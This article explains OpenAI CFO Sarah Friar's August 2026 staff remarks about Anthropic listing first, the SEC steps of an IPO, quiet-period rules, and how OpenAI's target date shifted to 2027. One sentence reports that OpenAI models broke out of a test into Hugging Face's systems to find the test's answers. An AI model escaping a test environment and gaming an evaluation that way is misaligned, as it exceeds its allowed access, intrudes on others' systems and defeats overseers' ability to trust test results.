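# OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar's August 2026 remarks to staff on Anthropic's IPO timeline

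## The two companies and the steps of a stock market listing

On 19 August 2026, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer (CFO) of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, told employees at a company-wide meeting that its main rival, Anthropic, might sell shares to the public first, perhaps in September, and that this was fine. Two unnamed insiders described the meeting to the broadcaster CNBC, and Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* summarizes CNBC's story. Anthropic did go first, but its shares did not begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange until 19 November 2026, after the biggest public stock offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and points to 2027 for its own offering.

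OpenAI, based in San Francisco and led by Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by co-founder Dario Amodei, makes the competing Claude models. It was founded in 2021 (Michigan Public, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so by law its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

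Friar joined OpenAI in 2024. CFO Dive reported that she would start that August and take over the finances from Brad Lightcap, who had continued to oversee them after moving from CFO to chief operating officer in 2022. She had worked at Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Salesforce, and had been through two stock market listings, but only the first followed the sequence that OpenAI and Anthropic entered in 2026. That was the 2015 initial public offering of the payments company Square, now called Block, where she was CFO. She then ran Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, and helped take it public in 2021, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Sarah Friar*. Nextdoor listed through a SPAC, according to NeuronFeed's *Sarah Friar*. A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business at a price the two sides negotiate between themselves.

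Coverage of the two companies uses a few financial terms. *Run rate*, or annualized revenue, is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July 2026. When a company grows this fast, its actual revenue over the past twelve months is far less than its run rate. *Valuation* is the price of one share times the number of shares. A private company's share price comes from its latest funding round, and Anthropic's valued it at $965 billion in the spring of 2026. An *operating loss* is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue, before interest and tax.

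### The confidential draft

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. A US company must first register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, by filing a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts, risks and owners.

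Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) explains that companies once had to file every version of this document publicly. In 2012, Congress allowed smaller companies going public to submit drafts privately. The SEC extended this option to companies of any size from 10 July 2017, under the terms in its *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). A company can now submit a draft S-1 for SEC staff to review before anyone else can see it.

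Outsiders cannot read the draft and may not know it exists unless the company announces it, usually in a few sentences. Anthropic announced its draft on 1 June 2026 without giving a price or number of shares. OpenAI did the same on 8 June.

This did not commit either company to a date. In the cover letter to its draft, a company confirms that it will publish the S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, but it never has to start marketing them. The procedure sets no deadline for listing, publishing or withdrawing. A company that gives up its plan does not have to publish anything, and the SEC undertakes to keep the drafts confidential as far as the law allows. Delay does create some work, because the company has to replace accounts that go out of date.

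Both companies described their filings this way. In a notice quoted by Michigan Public, Anthropic referred to "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. OpenAI said that it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*. Fortune (2026) nevertheless took Anthropic's announcement as a signal that the company meant to beat OpenAI to the market. That is a fair reading of intent, because a company with no plans to list would be unlikely to pay for the lawyers and auditors that a draft S-1 requires. But a confidential filing is very weak evidence of which month a company will list.

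### Comments, soundings and the quiet period

The SEC's staff respond to the draft with written comments. They might ask how the company counts revenue from a partner, or request more detail about a risk. The company then sends back a revised draft, and this can go on for several rounds. The staff check the company's disclosures but don't judge whether the shares are a good buy. Outsiders can't tell how far the review has progressed while it is under way.

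In the same months the company may ask large investors whether they would buy and at what price, which securities lawyers call testing the waters. An SEC rule of September 2019 lets every issuer hold these talks before or after it files, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2025). The talks are private, so the public depends on leaks to learn about them. After an Anthropic investor day in October 2026, for example, it leaked that some investors wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, well under the $2 trillion in earlier reports, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*.

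A company may say much less to everybody else. During the quiet period, the time around an IPO, securities law limits statements that could promote the shares. Breaking these limits is called "jumping the gun". The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to the rules, which the agency had not updated for more than 20 years. He argued that companies' communication with employees, customers and investors had changed since then, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Communication with employees matters here because a remark to a whole staff can end up in the press, as Friar's did.

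### The public S-1 and the 15-day rule

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, 21 weeks after the confidential draft (Anthropic, 2026). The filing made the company's accounts public, including the $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents it held on 30 June. The number of shares on offer and the price range were still blank.

The 15 days run from this public filing to the start of the roadshow, when a company and its banks market the shares. They give investors time to read the document before the marketing starts. In March 2025 the SEC opened confidential review to more kinds of registration but kept the 15 days, according to Debevoise's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025). Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) reports that an SEC advisory committee on small businesses heard suggestions in April 2026 to shorten or drop the wait.

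The SEC then issued several proposals in May. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, describes easier follow-on share sales, lighter disclosure for most listed companies, half-yearly instead of quarterly reports, and an end to the climate disclosure rules. None of them, as she describes them, changes the 15 days. By late June the SEC had made only one change final, to how it settles enforcement cases. Another law firm, White & Case, thought final rules on offerings were unlikely before 2027. *SEC Small Business Advisory Committee to Discuss IPO Modernization and Regulation Crowdfunding* (2026) announced that the committee would take up "IPO modernization" again on 27 October, which was the day after Anthropic published its S-1 under the existing rule.

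Congress is considering a shorter period. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill, H.R. 3381, that would let a company publish its S-1 as late as 10 days before the registration takes effect, which normally happens around the time the company sets its price. A roadshow of about a week would fit within those 10 days, so a company could start marketing almost as soon as it published. The INVEST Act, a wider package of securities bills, contains the same provision, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The House passed the package by 302 votes to 123, and it went to a Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*.

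For companies as large as these two, SEC staff require the 15-day wait between public filing and roadshow as a condition of confidential review. The staff reserved the right to modify the procedure, so they could in principle have shortened the wait with little formality. Anthropic's calendar suggests that they did not, since its roadshow began on 10 November, the 15th day after the public filing and the first day the rule allowed.

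### Roadshow, price and first trades

At the start of the roadshow, the company states how many shares are on offer and the price range it expects. Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion. Anthropic was selling about 801 million of them, and existing shareholders were selling the other 24 million and would keep the proceeds from those. The underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors, were to get an option to buy up to 15% more.

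Ordinary investors see more at this stage than at any other. Anthropic set up a website with a letter from its founders, the roadshow video and headline figures for the third quarter, including revenue of $17.0 billion. The public does not see the private meetings with large funds or the book in which the banks collect orders.

The company and its banks use that book to set a single price, usually on the evening before trading begins. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Wednesday 18 November as Anthropic's planned pricing date. The final price was $83 a share, above the top of the range, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

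The next day, buyers and sellers set the price on the exchange. The first trade was at $111.50, and the shares touched $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors who had bought at $83 had gained about $14 a share. None of that gain went to Anthropic, which had sold its shares the night before. From the first day of trading, anyone can also look up the company's market value, and analysts can use it as a *comparable*, a yardstick for valuing similar businesses, most obviously OpenAI.

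Employees and early investors mostly have to wait to sell their shares after an IPO, because a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for a set time, usually about six months, according to Orrick. The prospectus sets out the terms, so outsiders can see in advance when a large block of shares may reach the market. Staff at a private company depend on a tender offer, an organized sale in which they can sell shares at a set price. OpenAI was working toward one when it filed its draft in June, according to Axios.

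### The calendar for a September listing

Anthropic took 24 days to go from its public S-1 to its first trade, with no delay at the 15-day stage. The right-hand column shows the same timetable moved back so that trading opens on September 30.

| Step | Anthropic's dates | Same pace, for trading on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Public S-1 | 26 October | 6 September |
| Roadshow opens | 10 November | 21 September |
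| Pricing | 18 November | 29 September |
| First day of trading | 19 November | 30 September |

Because 6 September fell on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, the S-1 would in practice have had to be public by Friday the 4th. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* put the public filing slightly later, in the week of 8 September, with a roadshow from the 23rd and pricing at the end of the month. That schedule is feasible only if the roadshow lasts about five working days, and large companies tend to move more slowly. FutureSearch examined 22 large US offerings from 2019 to 2026 and found a median of 27.5 days between public filing and pricing, which would put the S-1 at 1 or 2 September.

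Anthropic would also have needed newer accounts, because an S-1 cannot go forward on out-of-date figures. According to FutureSearch, the company's accounts to 30 June expired on 12 November, 135 days after the quarter ended. By the same count, its accounts to 31 March expired on 13 August. A September offering therefore depended on Anthropic finishing its second-quarter accounts and on the SEC's staff having few questions about them.

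When Friar spoke on 19 August, Anthropic had between two and three weeks left in which to publish. September was still possible.

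## What Friar told staff on 19 August 2026 and how it was reported

Friar's remarks became public through a single news story by CNBC's Kate Rooney, who cited two unnamed people. HDFC SKY, an Indian brokerage service, says in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Signals 2027 IPO Timeline, Confirms Confidential Filing* (2026) that the story appeared within hours of the meeting and that both sources had attended. The Next Web's *OpenAI's CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026) describes them as people familiar with the comments, which could include people who were not at the meeting.

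No recording or transcript has come out. Nearly every English account has the same quotations because the outlets copied them from CNBC, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence. The story's detail is a better reason to trust it, since it includes several full sentences in Friar's own words and three exact figures from her slides. There is no sign that OpenAI has disputed any of it.

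### The remarks

Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," or sooner if "our business continues to inflect," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In finance, a business inflects when its growth turns sharply upward, so her condition for an earlier listing was that growth keep accelerating.

Several reports stated this condition more loosely. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), in *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026), wrote that OpenAI might list sooner if its business kept growing. OpenAI's revenue grew even in its disappointing second quarter, so it would have met that condition almost automatically. Long (龙), writing for the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn in *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态*, came closer to the original with "keeps accelerating."

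She then played down the IPO itself, telling staff it was "not a finish line" but "a milestone, another fundraise," and that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. Because OpenAI already has the cash an IPO would bring in, it can wait for a good moment to sell shares.

Friar reminded staff that both OpenAI and Anthropic had drafts with the SEC. According to Gizmodo, she saw "a chance" that Anthropic would "pull the cover off" its draft within weeks and list its shares in September. She added, "That's OK, we are running our own race."

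Pulling off the cover meant publishing the S-1, so Friar had the order of the steps right. Her timing also matched what reporters were hearing about Anthropic, so she could have made the remarks without private knowledge of its plans. On 13 August, Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic might go public as soon as the fall. A day after the meeting, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX's record IPO raise when it finally floats* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report, in which unnamed sources said Anthropic hoped to file by the end of August.

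CNBC's sources quoted no argument for why it would be fine for OpenAI to go public after Anthropic. The closest is the March funding, which supports the claim that OpenAI could afford to wait but has no bearing on what Anthropic might gain by going first.

### The slides

CNBC's sources shared three figures from Friar's slides, none of which concerned costs or losses. OpenAI's revenue run rate had risen 35% so far that quarter, its run rate from business customers had risen 50%, and its AI coding and work products had reached 20 million weekly active users.

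Neither percentage came with a starting figure, but CNBC had separately reported that the total run rate had recently passed $40 billion. If that was the level after the 35% rise, the run rate at the end of June was about $30 billion, and monthly revenue would then have risen from about $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion in seven weeks. This fits the $6.7 billion in revenue that OpenAI told investors it had made in the second quarter, an average of $2.2 billion a month. It also fits the company's explanation to investors, repeated by The Next Web, that growth picked up after it released a batch of new models in July.

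Since the total grew 35% while the enterprise part grew 50%, everything else, mainly consumer subscriptions, must have grown more slowly. If business customers had made up half of the run rate at the end of June, the other half would have grown by about 20%. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses.

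Seven weeks is a short period to measure, and these weeks followed a product launch. A run rate annualizes a burst of new sign-ups, whether or not the customers stay. The spurt seems to have ended by early December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, notes reports that sales growth had stalled and describes a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure. Friar's slides may well have been accurate in August, but the acceleration she made the condition for an early listing did not continue.

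Some outlets also changed what the figures measured. The Next Web attributes all 20 million users to the coding product, although the slide included people using OpenAI's tools for other kinds of work. Long relabels the run rate as annual recurring revenue (ARR), normally a narrower measure that counts subscriptions and other repeating contracts but excludes one-off sales.

### The week of the meeting

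Friar's remarks followed bad news about OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter to the second, and Anthropic had overtaken it. On 18 August, OpenAI said in a blog post that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models to meet stricter safety standards. Its models had earlier broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

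Accounts differ on when the revenue figures came out. Gizmodo says the Journal's report came out around the same time as Tuesday's blog post, and PYMNTS, writing on Wednesday evening, also dates the news about Anthropic's sales to Tuesday. But Phoenix dates the Journal's story to Wednesday evening.

None of these accounts has any evidence of why OpenAI held the meeting when it did, and large companies often hold such meetings on a fixed schedule. One popular reading is that Friar called it in response to the results. Long's article says so, and its headline describes the meeting as emergency "firefighting" after the results blew up. But if Phoenix is right, the Journal's story may have appeared only after she had finished speaking. Friar could still have chosen her slides with the bad quarter in mind, since figures for the current quarter were the obvious answer to it.

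Three senior executives had also left their posts since the start of July:

- Fidji Simo, who ran the product business, stepped down in July to recover from a long-term illness. The Next Web notes that some had seen her as a possible successor to Sam Altman.
- Brad Lightcap, Friar's predecessor as CFO, announced on Tuesday 11 August that he was leaving after eight years to "start something new." Forlini (2026) reported that he did not name the venture but said he was "not going far."
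- Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, left two days after Lightcap's announcement. She had been in the job for about eight months.

Dresser's exit is most relevant to the slides because Dresser, the executive responsible for sales, left six days before Friar told staff how well sales were growing.

CNBC reported that some of OpenAI's financial backers worried about disorder at the top. Brockman responded in an interview with the broadcaster on Monday 17 August, two days before the meeting. He said the turnover was not "actually that atypical" and that each departure drew unusual attention because so many people were watching OpenAI. That is a fair point about the coverage, but it doesn't explain why three senior people left their posts in such a short time, and Brockman was not a neutral judge. A week later Parekh, drawing on an article in The Verge, wrote that Altman remained chief executive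 but Brockman had taken over day-to-day operations and gained responsibilities with every departure.

### What Friar had said before

Friar had described an IPO as a step along the way since at least January 2025, so she did not come up with the idea to reassure staff after a bad quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that she called a listing "a potential station on the journey" and said she did not want to make it the destination. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion at the time.

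She returned to the idea on All-In, a podcast hosted by technology investors, the same week in June 2026 that Anthropic announced its confidential filing. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* quotes her calling an IPO "a milestone" and "just another way to fundraise." To show how little OpenAI depended on one, she compared its March funding round with the oil company Saudi Aramco's IPO, then the largest ever, which she put at about $30 billion.

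Friar was more dismissive of Anthropic on the podcast than she would be in August. She said its filing did not mean anything yet because a company still had to "run now the gauntlet of the SEC." Eleven weeks later, she told staff that Anthropic might complete that process within weeks. She described an IPO in much the same way both times, but by August she accepted that Anthropic could go public first, and she gave a year for OpenAI's IPO.

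OpenAI had not publicly given that year. Its statement on the June filing left the timing open, and Fortune quotes the company as saying it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." Altman was more definite in a message to employees, which journalists also obtained. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* reports that he expected a listing within a year, though it could come "sooner or later in that range."

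OpenAI's leaders therefore had good reason to think that Friar's words would get out. The June statement gave "we expect it to leak" as the reason for announcing the filing. Friar may therefore have been speaking to more than the people in the meeting. She could have used it to let investors hear about a 35% rise without issuing a statement, but nothing in the reports shows that she meant to.

### How the wording changed

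The phrase about the race was the first to change. Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*, an article in India's Free Press Journal, has "Running Its Own Race" in quotation marks in its headline. Friar had said "our own race." The different pronoun doesn't change her meaning, but the headline quotes words that nobody reported her saying. It also misspells her name.

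Translations changed the phrase further. In Chinese, Phoenix wrote that OpenAI has its own rhythm, and Long wrote that it is running on its own track. The South Korean site iNews24 (2026) translated the sentence faithfully in its article, but its headline quotes the CFO as saying that it is fine to be later than Anthropic. In CNBC's version, Friar allowed for "a chance" that Anthropic would list first. The Korean headline omits that condition, so someone who read only the headline would think she had conceded that Anthropic would list first.

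Kanchwala also made Anthropic's chances sound more likely by changing Friar's "a chance" to "a real possibility." Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI CFO Targets 2027 IPO as Users Hit One Billion* says she was answering a question about Anthropic. No other account mentions a question, and the quotation in Gizmodo begins "As you know," which reads more like Friar raising the subject herself.

PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI could list "this year" if the business kept inflecting. Those words are not Friar's. PYMNTS reasonably inferred them from "or sooner", since the only time sooner than 2027 was the rest of 2026, but she could have said that just to keep her options open. iNews24 took the same remark as a sign of delay and asked in its headline whether OpenAI was pushing its listing back to the next year. The Next Web took it as a commitment and wrote that OpenAI had "finally put a date" on its debut.

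*OpenAI计划将于2027年上市* (2026), an item from China's state broadcaster carried by the business news site 每经网, wrongly says that Friar disclosed the second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion at the meeting. According to other accounts, OpenAI gave this figure to investors and the Journal reported it. The item also presents her remarks as a plain statement by the CFO and omits the unnamed sources.

That last change, from a leak to a statement, matters most. The Next Web reported CNBC's sourcing correctly but then wrote that Friar's comment "puts that timing on the record." Enterprise DNA called it an "announcement." Newsquawk's *OpenAI CFO says will be public in 2027 or sooner, CNBC reports*, a note for financial traders, based its analysis on the mistake. It argued that on-the-record timing from a CFO is a stronger signal than the anonymous sourcing that usually comes before a large listing, but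 CNBC's story was itself anonymously sourced. The note also treats a filing as still to come, although OpenAI had submitted its draft S-1 ten weeks earlier.

No one has reported that Friar agreed to speak on the record. OpenAI did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment, and The Next Web, Gizmodo and Phoenix included no company statement about the meeting in their accounts. OpenAI could therefore change the date without contradicting anything it had published.

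Brockman spoke on the record at a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, on 4 November. According to Kitson, he said OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027. This supports CNBC's account of the target, but it is a weaker promise than the one Friar reportedly made, because a company can be ready to list and still choose not to.

### What the quiet period allowed

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a company that plans to sell shares to the public from offering them, in speech or writing, until it has filed a registration statement. After filing, the company may make spoken offers, but a written offer must take the form of a prospectus that meets the Act's requirements. A draft under confidential review does not count as filed, so OpenAI was still under the stricter pre-filing rule in August, even though it had sent its draft to the SEC in June.

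The SEC has long applied the word "offer" to publicity that stirs up interest in a coming sale, even when it mentions no price and asks nobody to buy. Lawyers call this conditioning the market. Newsquawk used almost the same phrase in its note when it suggested that finance chiefs make such remarks to begin "conditioning investors and employees." Newsquawk presented this as ordinary practice, but if it were true of Friar's talk, it would be the beginning of a legal problem.

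The SEC has written exceptions into its rules, and what a company may say depends largely on the audience.

Rule 135 lets a company publicly announce a planned offering in a short notice. The notice can give the company's name, the kind and amount of securities, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the purpose. It must say that it is not an offer, and it can't name the banks. Rule 169 protects factual business information that a private company regularly releases to people such as customers and suppliers. It does not cover forecasts, or anything the company releases as part of its effort to sell the shares.

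Rule 163B, adopted in 2019, permits "testing the waters" talks, in which a company and its banks may show large institutional investors figures that the public has not seen, as long as nothing conflicts with the registration statement.

No rule gives a company general permission to promote its IPO to its staff. Employees often hold shares or options and may want to buy more, and what they hear can reach outsiders. A company can still run its business and tell staff how the business is doing, but careful companies first have their lawyers review what they plan to tell staff.

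By these standards the remark about Anthropic looks safe, because it concerned another company's shares and made OpenAI's own IPO sound less exciting. Rule 135 allows information like the 2027 date, but a spoken aside meets the rule's conditions only if the speaker includes the required disclaimer.

The slides are harder to defend. If OpenAI shows its staff run rates at every such meeting, it could argue that these were routine business information. But Rule 169 was written with customers and suppliers in mind, and Friar reportedly presented the figures at the same meeting where she gave a date for the IPO and said it could move up if growth accelerated, which ties the numbers to the offering. In OpenAI's favor, a 2027 listing was more than four months away, which left time for any effect on investors to fade. Her appearance on All-In was arguably riskier, since she discussed an IPO publicly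 within days of OpenAI announcing its own filing.

The best-known precedent is Groupon, the discount-voucher company, which filed its S-1 publicly in June 2011. In August its chief executive, Andrew Mason, sent employees a long memo defending the company's accounting and prospects against critics. He said that sales were rising while marketing costs fell. The technology site AllThingsD published the memo almost at once, and newspapers later reported that the SEC had questioned Groupon about it. Groupon postponed its roadshow, though falling markets were also a reason, and completed its IPO that November.

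Mason's memo and Friar's presentation both gave staff encouraging figures at a time of bad press, and in both cases the figures leaked. Groupon was closer to going public, however, with a public S-1 on file and its share sale weeks away. Investors could also read Mason's memo in full, while outsiders have only a few sentences and three numbers from Friar.

Groupon's experience suggests that the practical risk for OpenAI was awkward correspondence with the SEC and perhaps a delay, since the SEC can hold up a registration until the effect of the publicity has worn off. In a more serious case, investors who bought after an unlawful offer can sue to get their money back. No regulator, shareholder or securities lawyer appears to have objected publicly to what Friar said.

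## How OpenAI's listing date moved to 2027

When Friar told staff in August 2026 that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, the press had been linking her to a 2027 listing for ten months. During that time, the expected date had moved up to late 2026 and then back to 2027. Most of these changes became known through leaks, and OpenAI has never announced a date.

### The first reports of 2027

In late October 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, finished a restructuring that gave it ordinary shares it could sell on an exchange. In a livestream that week Altman called an IPO "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have," but did not say when it would happen.

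The reports of a 2027 listing came from unnamed people. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) that Friar had told some associates the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers expected it around late 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we could not possibly have set a date." Someone involved in the discussions told Muppidi, for *Why OpenAI Is Likely to Tap Private Investors Again*, that a listing might not happen before 2027, partly because it would probably be one of the largest in history.

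Friar publicly played down the idea a week later, at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She said that an "IPO is not on the cards right now" and that she didn't want to get "wrapped around an IPO axle," according to NDTV's *IPO Not On The Cards*. She also said the restructuring did not signal an imminent listing, according to *OpenAI is not working on an IPO yet, CFO says* (Lamba, 2025). Her words were compatible with a target of 2027, which was still more than a year away. Lamba's headline goes further than Friar did, and it is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that OpenAI had already discussed raising $60 billion or more.

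Altman was vaguer in December, telling the *Big Technology Podcast* that he did not know whether OpenAI would list in 2026 (Fortune, 2025) and that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes two reasons he gave for listing eventually: OpenAI needed "lots of capital," and it would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits." He probably meant a US rule that makes a private company publish regular accounts once it has about 2,000 registered shareholders, not counting staff who received their shares as pay.

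### Altman's push for 2026 and Friar's doubts

The date moved up in January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter, had begun informal talks with banks and had hired finance executives for the listing (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). The Journal also suggested that OpenAI wanted to list before Anthropic. If so, some of OpenAI's leaders thought being first was worth hurrying for, seven months before Friar told staff that going second was fine.

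In early April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Friar had told colleagues earlier in the year that OpenAI would not be ready to list in 2026, because of the procedural and organizational work still to do and the risks from its spending commitments. Its source was one person who had spoken to her. Zitron quotes the passage in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*. Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, which also relays The Information's report that he had left Friar out of several discussions about infrastructure and capital.

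The Journal published its own account in late April. *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO* (Low, 2026) reproduces it. According to people familiar with the matter, Friar had told executives and directors that OpenAI needed better internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, to meet a public company's reporting standards. Some of them said Altman favored a faster timeline. The two publications may have shared a source, but the Journal cited several people, and Friar's reported position was consistent with what Reuters had heard in October.

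Her position is also what one would expect from a CFO. The chief executive and CFO of a listed US company must personally certify its accounts every quarter and can be prosecuted for knowingly certifying false ones, so a CFO who doubts the company's financial controls has good reason to want more time before listing.

Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, suspected that Friar had seen something troubling in the finances, though he said he was guessing. He pointed out that in August 2025 she had stopped reporting to Altman and started reporting to the product chief, Fidji Simo, which is unusual for a CFO. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Zitron that he could not recall the CFO of any major technology company taking issue with its IPO plans before a listing.

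OpenAI's denials were about a separate dispute over computing. The Journal had also reported that Friar worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and that any suggestion of a division over this was "ridiculous." The next day the company said there was "no truth" to a rift between them over computing resources. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from that week, also describes the joint statement as a response to reports of friction over compute spending. Neither statement, as the Journal quoted it, denied that the two disagreed about the IPO date.

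Friar told Bloomberg in an interview on 30 April that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level", but would not claim that it had hit every target (*OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). She was responding to the reports of missed targets, and again not to those about the IPO. The technology analyst Gene Munster thought the Journal's story was true but that people were over-analyzing it (Roytburg, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, 2026).

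By May the press was describing the disagreement as a choice between two dates. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* described Friar as "pushing to delay" the listing to 2027 and Altman as wanting the fourth quarter of 2026. This went slightly further than the April reports, in which she had said only that 2026 was too early.

For a few weeks, OpenAI seemed likely to follow Altman's timetable. It defeated Elon Musk's lawsuit to undo its restructuring, and the Journal and the Financial Times reported that it might file within days. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Is Laying Groundwork For A $1 Trillion September IPO* cited their reports that it could list as soon as September.

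### The June filing and the retreat from 2026

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it left the timing of the listing open, although Rule 135 would have let it state an expected date. According to OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), filing gave the company "the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best." The same day, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that the listing could still come as soon as the fall.

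Altman forecast a listing "within the next year" in a Slack message to staff, which The Information reported on 10 June. The year from that date included both Altman's fourth-quarter date and the first half of 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment to PYMNTS on the message.

He also gave two reasons the date might move within that range. If AI began to improve itself quickly (recursive self-improvement), OpenAI might do better to stay private while "the technology and the world may change in surprising ways." But the cost of computing might force the company to raise money sooner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. The headline already treated the message as a delay, which was a reasonable reading of the tone, although the message did not rule out 2026.

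The New York Times reported the delay more firmly on 25 June. Citing three people involved in the discussions, it said OpenAI was leaning toward 2027, according to The Decoder. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He told them that any valuation below $1 trillion was a nonstarter, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of the Times report. The advisers were also worried about volatile technology stocks and the fall in the shares of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had gone public that month.

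Bloomberg and CNBC followed on 26 June. According to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was weighing a listing as late as 2027, and CNBC reported that the company had set no date and held no meetings with investors ahead of an IPO. The advisers who doubted that the market would pay $1 trillion were therefore giving a professional opinion, without any indication from investors of the price they would accept.

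The reports immediately changed expectations. By early July, traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, put the chance of a listing before 1 January 2027 at 33%, according to Outlook Money. They put the chance that OpenAI would officially announce its IPO at 59% by 1 March and 73% by June.

### Altman and Brockman after August

Friar's "2027, or sooner" on 19 August left open a 2026 listing if growth kept accelerating. In a recorded interview on 11 September with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, Altman was asked whether the IPO would come in 2026 or 2027. He said, "I would say not 2026." According to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), this was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year.

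Altman ruled out a 2026 listing but did not promise one in 2027. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) and *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reflected this in their headlines. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) presented his answer as a new date. Estrada wrote more carefully that the IPO could come "in 2027 or later."

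Slower growth does not seem to have prompted Altman's answer. Three days before the interview, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's run rate had risen 20% from June to July. On those figures, OpenAI was still meeting the condition she had said in August might bring the listing forward, but Altman ruled out 2026 anyway.

Brockman said on the record on 4 November that he expected OpenAI to be ready to go public in 2027. When an interviewer asked whether it could list that year, he said yes, according to Kitson. But OpenAI was also trying to raise about $30 billion privately, in part to strengthen its finances in case the 2027 listing was delayed.

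The latest evidence is Brockman's 3 December memo to staff. Bloomberg saw it and published parts the next day, so the quotations come from a document rather than someone's memory of a meeting. "We're going to become a public company," he wrote, adding that investors would look harder at the company's business figures. The published passages give no year, but Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in 2027.

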